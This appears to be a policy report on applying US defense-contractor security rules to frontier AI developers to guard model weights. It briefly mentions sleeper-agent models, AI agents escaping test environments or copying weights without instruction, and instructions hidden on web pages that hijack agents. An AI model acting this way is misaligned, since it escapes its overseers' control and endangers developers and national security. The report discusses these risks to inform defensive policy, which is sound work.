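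The bill's reporting section calls for procedures to protect trade secrets and other sensitive information in the reports. But it has no equivalent of the rule that an incident reported under the cyber clause must not, by itself, count as evidence of poor security. Lawyers might therefore advise a developer to interpret "credible evidence" narrowly.

S. 4656 would also bar the department from using AI to select nuclear targets, and would restrict autonomous weapons and the use of AI to track people in the United States. These subjects are much more contested than the reporting duties, and lawmakers who support the duties could still vote against the bill because of these limits. S. 5601 has both a Republican and a Democratic sponsor and appears to focus on security, so its reporting provisions may have a better chance of passing.

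#### The House amendment

Representative Jackson of Texas filed a milder proposal in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), for the House version of the 2027 defense bill. It would direct the department to issue voluntary guidance on insider threats and espionage within 180 days, then assess the risks and update the guidance within a year of enactment. The guidance would identify the jobs and systems that need extra protection and cover vetting, access controls, auditing and monitoring.

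The amendment expressly states that contractors would not have to adopt any of the measures. It has no minimum contract value, so the guidance would be for small AI contractors as well as large ones. It would help a company that wants to protect itself but does not know how. It would not require vetting by a company that finds it too slow or too intrusive. In the case of the researcher with the personal drive, the developer would have had good advice on preventing the theft but would not have had to report it.

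### The defense bill for fiscal year 2027

These proposals could still become law as part of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2027, but Congress had not agreed on a final version by mid-November 2026. The House narrowly passed its version on July 22 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Senate Democrats had already blocked debate on the Senate version for reasons unrelated to AI security, namely its cost and the conflict with Iran.

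The House version would create a program to report and track AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The House Armed Services Committee's earlier summary, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, describes the program as covering AI "within the Department of Defense". The program would be useful if a military AI system malfunctioned or someone tampered with it, but it seems less likely to cover a theft from a developer's own training cluster.

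According to PRIA's legislative summary, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, the Senate version would also require contractors that use AI to submit an "AI bill of materials", a machine-readable list of what goes into their AI systems. They would have to update it within 48 hours of changes. The department could use these lists to find every contractor that relies on a compromised component, but the lists would do little to stop someone from copying the weights.

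The Senate version would also lower a threshold for reporting foreign influence from $5 million to $500,000. This appears to be the threshold in Section 847, which would extend ownership reviews to unclassified contracts. The developer with the $200 million contract is above both figures, so the change would matter more to AI startups with small defense contracts and foreign investors. Their cases would add to a review process that is already slow.

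The Senate bill also includes grants of up to $100,000 to help small businesses pay for CMMC Level 2 assessments. The program is capped at $50 million, enough for 500 grants of that size, so it would help only a small fraction of defense suppliers.

Staff from both chambers began reconciling the two versions in September. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported on November 17 that a final vote was unlikely before December. It still forecast that the bill would become law, probably after negotiators removed or changed many of the more partisan House provisions. Senator Tim Kaine expected the dispute over defense spending to end at the same time, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. An argument about warships and Iran could therefore delay the AI provisions, or negotiators could drop them from the final text for lack of time to settle them.

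| Measure | Who has duties or receives advice | Status in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Section 1513 | Contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department | Law; requirements depend on the department's framework |
| Section 6601 | Developers may use the NSA's guidance | Law; guidance is voluntary |
| S. 5601 | Large AI contractors that meet both spending tests | Pending |
| S. 4656 | Contractors that provide a designated frontier model | Pending |
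| House amendment | AI contractors may use the guidance | Proposed; not law |
| House 2027 incident program | Mainly the department itself | Passed the House; pending |
| Senate 2027 bill of materials | Contractors that use AI | Pending |

No measure in the table had failed outright, but the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which will have Democratic majorities in both chambers.

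### Companies that do not sell to the department

All the binding measures above apply only to companies that have or seek a defense contract or similar agreement. The department's dealings with Anthropic show how easily a frontier developer can end up outside such rules for reasons unrelated to its security.

Anthropic was one of four companies that received $200 million contracts in 2025. In February 2026 it publicly disputed contract terms with the department. In May the department announced new agreements with eight companies, including SpaceX, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, but not Anthropic. The Vanguard USA reported that the dispute, over limits on military use of Anthropic's Claude models, was continuing in October.

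Being left out of the May agreements did not necessarily end Anthropic's duties under earlier ones. But if the company stopped selling to the department altogether, Section 1513's future requirements would not apply to it, and neither S. 5601 nor S. 4656 would require it to report a theft of its weights. It would fall outside these security requirements because of a dispute over how the military may use its model, even though foreign intelligence services would want the weights just as much as before.

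A developer might also leave because the rules cost too much. For an AI developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, a $200 million contract is worth 0.4 percent of that revenue. In the example from the previous section, isolating the company's computing could waste $1 billion a year, five times the value of the whole contract. If the department required that degree of isolation, the developer would save money by giving up the contract. A shipyard that sells mainly to the Navy doesn't have that choice, so the department can demand much more from a traditional defense contractor than from an AI company with many other customers.

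Some developers might accept expensive rules anyway, because they hope for larger contracts or want good relations with the government. Crowell & Moring also suggests that the department's requirements could become a de facto standard for the wider market. This is plausible for developers that sell to the military, because they would find it awkward to guard the same weights carefully for one customer and loosely for everyone else. Their commercial customers would then get the same protection, and other buyers, such as banks, might start to ask for it too. But a developer that turned down defense work could still save money and move faster by ignoring the standard, at least until its customers insisted on it.

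## What would and would not carry over to frontier AI developers

Defense security rules are part of a deal in which the government pays a company and the company guards the government's secrets the way the government wants. A frontier AI developer makes its most valuable secret itself, with its investors' money. Some defense rules would therefore have no legal basis at an AI company, and others would have one but would fit badly with how the company works.

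### Why the government can't simply classify model weights

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, governs most classification in the United States. An official may classify information only if four conditions hold:

- The official has the authority to classify.
- The government owns the information, controls it, produced it, or had someone produce it.
- The information belongs to one of the order's categories, such as military plans or technology relating to national security.
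- The official can describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably cause.

The government could easily describe the damage that disclosing some models' weights would cause. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview identified thousands of zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. But Anthropic trained that model for itself, so the weights don't meet the condition of government ownership or control. Buying access doesn't change this, because the classification order defines control as the originating agency's authority to regulate access to the information, and a customer with a license to one copy has no such authority over the original.

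If the Defense Department instead paid a developer to train a special version of a model on military data, an official could classify that version because the developer produced it for the government. The commercial model it started from would stay unclassified, even if nearly all the weights in the two models were the same.

Two older laws can restrict information that private people produce. The Atomic Energy Act restricts data on nuclear weapon design regardless of who produced it. In 1979 the government persuaded a federal judge to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its author had pieced together without access to classified files. The government dropped the case after others published similar material, so no appeals court ruled on this use of the law. The Invention Secrecy Act lets the government forbid an inventor to disclose the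 contents of a patent application, but an AI developer can avoid this by keeping its weights as a trade secret and not applying for a patent.

*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) proposes a new classification system that would treat the riskiest models, and the methods for building them, as state secrets. Such a system would probably require a statute like the Atomic Energy Act. A president could rewrite the executive order on how agencies label information, but that order would not by itself bind a company that has signed no security agreement. Congress would also have to decide whether the owner of a secret model could still sell access to it, and whether the government owed the owner compensation.

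A simpler law could require developers to protect their weights without calling them state secrets. Section 1513 already takes this approach for AI that the Defense Department buys. The executive order on frontier AI that President Trump signed in June 2026 couldn't provide the legal basis for the rest of the industry, because it only asks developers to voluntarily give the government early access to their most capable models. The order rules out reading its own provisions as authority for mandatory licensing, so Congress could still require licenses later. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* describes the order less precisely, as explicitly prohibiting mandatory licensing.

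### How the two kinds of company differ

| | Defense contractors | Frontier AI developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner of the secret | Usually the government | The company |
| Source of security duties | Contracts and security agreements | Mostly the company's own policies |
| Number of companies | More than 337,000, with subcontractors | Probably about a dozen in the United States |
| People with access | For classified work, US citizens with rare exceptions | Anyone the company chooses |
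| Use of the secret | Often on a closed network or in a workshop | On servers that answer customers over the internet |
| Time between new versions | Often years | Often months |

The small number of frontier developers makes regulation easier. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a framework from Anthropic that would cover only companies that train very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. Most of the industry would fall outside it. A regulator could send its own inspectors to every covered company.

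A developer also depends on chipmakers, data center operators and cloud providers, so a regulator that watched only the developers would miss much of the risk. The government's nuclear laboratories now share data with AI companies, and CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* argues that as the laboratories become harder to break into, attackers have more reason to try a partner with weaker security. The cyber clause deals with this by making contractors pass their duties down to suppliers. That would help less with hardware, where a developer may have no other supplier. Arnold cites a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which found that AI data centers contain Chinese parts that could serve as back doors and have no available alternatives.

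Staffing is a bigger difference. By some measures, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come originally from China, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). That figure is based on where researchers earned their first degrees, so it doesn't show how many people at US developers are Chinese citizens today. Even if the share of Chinese citizens at a US developer were half as large, a rule limiting access to US citizens would probably exclude people the company could not quickly replace.

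Isolating sensitive information is harder for AI developers than for most contractors, because developers earn money by letting strangers use their models over the internet. A contractor can lock a submarine design in an isolated room and still build the submarine. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, told AI Frontiers that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody could extract its weights. Researchers have recovered parts of one OpenAI model just by sending it queries. A rival can also use distillation, training a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers. Contractors face a similar risk because a foreign buyer might learn as much by taking a missile apart, but the government decides who may buy missiles.

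Isolation is therefore most useful for models that a developer has not released. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* points out that these are also targets for sabotage. Researchers have built "sleeper agent" models that appear harmless in tests and behave maliciously later, and a foreign intelligence service could try to plant such behavior in a model intended for the US military. SP 800-171 would be a poor guide against sabotage because it concentrates on keeping information confidential. A rule for AI would also have to ensure that nobody had altered the weights or the training data.

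The faster pace of AI would be a problem mainly for security measures specific to AI. General measures such as multifactor authentication protect next year's model about as well as this year's, but AI-specific ones, such as limits on how much data can leave a server that holds weights, would go out of date. A regulator would need a quicker way to update those than the rulemaking that took CMMC from announcement in 2019 to contracts in 2025.

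Neither defense contractors nor AI developers have to show that they could stop an attack by a state. The contractors' 110 requirements reach only SL3 on RAND's scale. Developers choose their own targets, and some have aimed lower. Nevo found that Google DeepMind, in version 2.0 of its safety framework, planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI's plan at the time set no specific security benchmark for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both plans date from 2025, and the companies may have raised their targets since.

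### Which parts of the defense system would transfer

#### Clearances

Security clearances would work badly as a general requirement for access to model weights. Suppose 300 people at a developer can access the weights and 120 of them are not US citizens. Under the manual for classified work, nearly all of the 120 would lose their access, however trustworthy they were. The other 180 could wait months or years for the government to finish its checks.

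Nuclear power plants offer a more promising model, and Nevo cites them as a precedent for changing employment law to allow stricter screening. Anyone who wants unescorted access to a plant's protected areas must pass a background check and psychological assessment, and supervisors then watch for worrying changes in behavior. The plant's operator decides who gets access, and noncitizens can qualify. Nevo proposes that CISA and DCSA design a process for AI staff that balances security against the speed of hiring.

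Defense contractors can also employ foreigners on sensitive unclassified work. Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Contractors, chipmakers and universities therefore write technology control plans, which specify who may see which technology and under what conditions. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues that AI developers should do the same, so that most employees get the access they need and only a few cases require a license. Decades of use show that companies can operate under these plans, but not how much theft the plans prevent. Full clearances don't rule out theft either, since Chi Mak, who was convicted of conspiring to export defense technology to China, was a US citizen with a Secret clearance.

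A few clearances would still be useful for letting a developer's security staff read classified warnings. This would not require a citizenship rule for the research teams.

#### Review of foreign owners

An AI developer could already fill in the disclosure form that defense contractors use. If a foreign state's investment fund bought 6 percent of the developer's shares without a board seat, the remedy under the defense rules would be a board resolution and an annual certificate, which would cost almost nothing. RAND's SL4 benchmark also calls for vetting investors.

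The timing of reviews would have to change because developers raise money often, and a review that commonly takes 40 weeks could last longer than the gap between two funding rounds. The forms would also need questions about foreign data centers and cloud customers, because a host country may have more power over the servers than a minority shareholder has over the board. Evidence that these reviews protect secrets is weak even for contractors, as MITRE's call for a full study suggests.

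#### Insider threat programs

Insider threat programs would transfer most easily, and a developer can start one without waiting for a law. The main change would be to look for unusual access to model weights and the code behind them, where a cleared contractor looks for someone copying documents.

Anne Neuberger, who was the National Security Agency's chief risk officer after the Snowden leaks, told AI Frontiers that the agency had to recognize that "trusted insiders could pose real threats". The agency began requiring two authorized people to approve high-risk tasks and actions involving sensitive data, and it monitored staff for abnormal behavior. Public evidence doesn't show how many leaks these measures have prevented. An AI developer could similarly require two people to approve any export of model weights, but this wouldn't stop a researcher from describing a training method to a friend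 at a foreign company.

#### Incident reports

The 72-hour reporting requirement would carry over if Congress changed the trigger so that developers had to report theft of their own weights. The rule should also cover theft without hacking, such as an employee leaving with the weights on a drive.

An AI developer's own models can also break its security. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes ten voluntary practices for such cases, which NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October 2026. The agencies define a control incident as one in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's controls. The definition excludes cases where an attacker tricked the agent, for example with instructions hidden on a web page.

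If an AI agent copies model weights to an outside server, the developer may not know for weeks whether the agent acted unprompted, which would be a control incident, or followed instructions planted by a foreign intelligence service, which would be an ordinary cybersecurity incident. A mandatory rule should therefore set the same reporting deadline for both.

A reporting rule for frontier AI developers would need to define clearly what they must report. The best evidence on reporting comes from Transportation Command, whose contractors read its requirement more narrowly than it intended and sent it almost no reports. Developers would also need some protection against having their reports used to prove fault, which contractors partly have.

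#### Outside certification

The shortage of assessors that troubled CMMC would hardly arise with a dozen companies, but finding assessors with enough skill would be harder. Representative Josh Gottheimer said in November 2026 that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. He was referring to tests of what models can do, but assessors who can't see classified information about attack methods would also struggle to judge a developer's defenses.

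Government assessors would therefore suit AI developers better than private ones, at least for the parts of the network that hold weights. Audits found that some defense contractors' self-scores were badly wrong, which supports having someone other than the company check its security. The contractors' experience doesn't show that an assessor could certify protection against a leading intelligence agency, because CMMC was never meant to do that.

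#### Threat information

Government knowledge of foreign hackers would be as useful to AI developers as to contractors. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, argues that sharing this knowledge would help the companies and national security. CSIS suggests designating frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure, which would give them access to federal threat intelligence and rapid help after an attack. It also wanted Congress to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages companies to exchange information by protecting them from liability.

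Nevo proposes that the intelligence agencies collect information specifically on plots to steal or sabotage AI, and issue regular reports and emergency warnings. In the defense case, the FBI often couldn't tell which hacked companies worked for Transportation Command. That failure would be easy to avoid with frontier AI developers, because there are few enough to keep on a short list.

### The case for defense-style duties

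Advocates of these duties argue from companies' financial incentives. Nevo gives the example of a foreign adversary that plants a back door in a model for use in wartime. The back door doesn't hurt the developer's profits in peacetime, so the developer has little commercial reason to pay to find it. A developer that does pay risks falling behind competitors that don't. A common rule would remove that disadvantage among the companies it covers, but not against foreign competitors.

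This argument is stronger for AI developers than for many contractors. When a contractor loses a government design, the government can hold the contractor to account under the contract. Nobody outside an AI company has a similar claim over its weights, although their theft could harm the whole country.

Arnold argues that commercial companies can't be left to face "a determined, state-level adversary" alone. He would leave low-risk models almost unregulated and require transparency, safety evaluations and some secrecy for a middle tier. The highest tier would need government-audited data centers and staff with federal vetting, clearances and insider threat training. He also wants the government to share the cost. His evidence of current weakness comes largely from Gladstone's report, which describes attacks that could paralyze a data center for less than $20,000. Gladstone had unusual inside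 access, but outsiders can't check most of its claims.

Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (November 30, 2026) that Washington must treat the security of AI companies as a national security responsibility rather than "a private business decision". A president can act faster than Congress, particularly by sharing intelligence or writing terms into government contracts. But without a new law, the president would have little power to impose permanent security duties on a developer that doesn't sell to the government.

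*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal that circulated in November, would place federal examiners inside the most advanced AI companies, with full access to facilities and models. It draws on the Defense Contract Management Agency, which stations staff inside contractors' plants to monitor weapons production. The examiners would check whether safeguards match each model's risk and protect the model from theft and misuse. First, NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and several security and health agencies would have six months to publish a hazard scale.

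The comparison with weapons plants supports having people on site, but not much more. The agency's staff are there because the government is buying the product, and they mainly check quality, cost and schedule. DCSA, which does look for spies, visits only periodically. The proposal's other models, federal examiners at big banks and nuclear plants, fit AI companies better because the government oversees those businesses whether or not they sell it anything. Presence isn't enough, though. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but hadn't made the bank fix them quickly enough.

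Some support comes from the industry itself. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to require frontier developers to secure the systems they control, after OpenAI's own models escaped a test environment and broke into another company, Hugging Face. That incident is evidence of weak internal controls, which a foreign intelligence service might also exploit, but it isn't evidence of foreign theft. Rob Wiblin goes further in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, a podcast for the career advice group 80,000 Hours. He says it seems "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing weights, though he cites no documented case, and that Congress could make companies fix this before they train more powerful models.

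### Objections and replies

#### Checklists miss state attackers

A contractor can meet all 110 requirements and still be vulnerable to attack by a leading intelligence agency. Critics of defense-style rules can reasonably expect the same at AI companies, where security staff might spend their time collecting evidence for an assessor instead of looking for intruders.

Nevo proposes that the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA test developers by attacking strategically important AI systems in quarterly "live-fire" exercises. The agencies would use zero-days, physical break-ins and deception, and would sometimes start with an employee's login to imitate a rogue insider. The company would then have to quickly fix any critical weaknesses. These exercises would measure a developer's resistance to state attackers far better than a document review would.

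The exercises would also require scarce specialists. Running them quarterly at a dozen developers would mean 48 a year, by teams whose skills the government also wants for its own spying. The agencies might hold back their best zero-days, because using one in an exercise risks exposing it. A developer could then pass the exercise and still be breached by a foreign service that used its best zero-days.

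Another reply is to write a better list, as Thiergart and colleagues have begun to do with their SL5 standard. Protection at that level would resemble the rooms where the government handles its most sensitive classified material. AI Frontiers describes these rooms as having thick walls, armed guards, computers with no outside connection, and a ban on phones and even fitness trackers. An AI data center would need more, including checks on where its chips and other components came from. Few people have run such a facility at the scale of a frontier training cluster, so the standard remains largely untested.

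Standard lists of security controls still have some value. Russian hackers got into cleared contractors through weak passwords and unpatched software, and a developer that leaves the same gaps makes theft easy, even for a state capable of more sophisticated methods.

#### Research would slow down

Strict controls take researchers' time and can leave chips idle. Mitch and colleagues at RAND warn that overly strict requirements could limit innovation, shut out small firms and harm US competitiveness. If the rules slowed an American developer so much that a Chinese one overtook it, the model they protected would matter less.

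The thresholds in Anthropic's framework would deal with most of the problem for small firms. On speed, Nevo proposes "optionality", or developing the tools for SL5 now without necessarily using all of them yet. The government would fund research on secure hardware and software and build a small pilot facility that could run finished models but not train new ones from scratch. Full-scale secure data centers, costing tens of billions of dollars, would follow. Companies could keep working as usual until a model became important enough to justify the strictest protection.

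This would hinder research less, but it depends on someone recognizing the right moment. Nevo suggests that the pilot facility could take in models found to be critical only after training. By then the weights have spent months on a less secure cluster, and a foreign intelligence service may already have a copy. Moving the original to the facility would not undo such a theft. To prevent one, the developer would have to decide before or during training, when it knows less about what the model will be able to do.

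#### Talented people would leave

Security rules can also drive away the people a developer most depends on. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. Manhattan Project scientists accepted isolation in the 1940s, but they didn't have competing offers from rich private companies.

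Nevo replied that critics exaggerate what SL5 would require. Most work at a developer doesn't need direct access to the best model's full weights, so the strictest rules would apply only to small groups. Everyone else could use the model through a controlled interface.

He is probably right about most employees, but the small groups may include some of the people a company most needs to keep. Securing the weights also doesn't protect the research ideas behind them, which many more employees know. A law that guarded those ideas as closely as the weights would affect far more of the staff, and his reply would no longer hold.

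#### The government would gain leverage over private companies

An agency that can suspend a company's right to work can use that power for reasons unrelated to security. Events in 2026 made this a practical concern. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) says the US government made two of the country's most capable models unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) counts 19 days and says the models were Anthropic's and the government used an export control order.

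The Defense Department had also labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defense contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued, and the case was unresolved in June. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, warned that giving officials a say in who gets early access to models could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. In *Locked Down*, a longer essay on the same danger, Leicht expects governments to take control of frontier AI in any case and argues for security measures that spread power as well as concentrate it.

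Copying the contractors' system unchanged would make this problem worse. DCSA can refuse a clearance to any company it judges an unacceptable risk. This discretion is defensible when the government is choosing whom to trust with its own secrets and a refused company can still sell to commercial customers. A developer refused under a general law would have no other business, so the same discretion would give officials power over its survival.

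Procedural rules can limit that power. De Mooy wants published thresholds, deadlines and results that outsiders can understand. She points out that export rules have long set public limits, such as key lengths for encryption, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. Under Anthropic's draft bill, only the Commerce Department could try to stop a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such limits, but other developers would also benefit.

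The June shutdown also weakens the objection in one respect, because the government took those models offline when no law set security duties for AI developers. A company might have more protection from political pressure than it has now if it could show that it had met a clear standard and if a court had to approve any shutdown.

### How nuclear law divides the responsibility

Federal law excuses private nuclear power companies from some of the duty to defend against foreign states. Under 10 CFR 50.13, a reactor license applicant does not have to include design features or other measures specifically to protect against attacks or sabotage by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". The Atomic Energy Commission adopted the rule in 1967 because it considered defense against hostile states a job for the military and the security agencies. An opponent of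 two planned reactors in Florida argued that the plant should have to withstand an attack from nearby Cuba. A federal appeals court rejected his challenge in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968).

Plant operators still need strong defenses. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which now regulates reactors, defines a "design basis threat" that every plant must be able to defeat. It includes well-trained, armed attackers who may have inside help, vehicle bombs or the ability to launch a cyberattack. The commission tests the guards with mock assaults at least once every three years. In practice, a plant doesn't have to shoot down an enemy's bombers, but it does have to stop a small team of saboteurs whoever sent them, since the guards can't know who did.

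The rule on reported intrusions gives defense contractors a narrower protection. It limits what the government may infer from a break-in, but contractors' duties stay the same even if the attacker might be a state.

An AI version of the nuclear rule might require developers to stop every attacker that SL3 or SL4 is meant to stop, and leave the government to defend against top-priority operations by the most capable states. A company could comply with this rule, but it might be impossible to comply with a law that required SL5 today. Inspectors would also know which attackers to imitate in a test.

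The government can't defend a developer's network the way it defends the airspace over a reactor. An air raid on a reactor would be an open act of war, and fear of retaliation helps deter it. Foreign intelligence services steal files in peacetime, often unnoticed, by working inside the company's systems or through its staff. Officials couldn't stop the theft without sensors or people inside the company, which brings back the worry about leverage.

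If Congress excused developers from defending against the most capable states and gave no agency that job, nobody would be responsible for stopping the attackers most likely to succeed. The government-owned data centers Nevo proposes, which private partners would help run, come closest to providing the government's share of the defense. But he says no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against attacks by those states.
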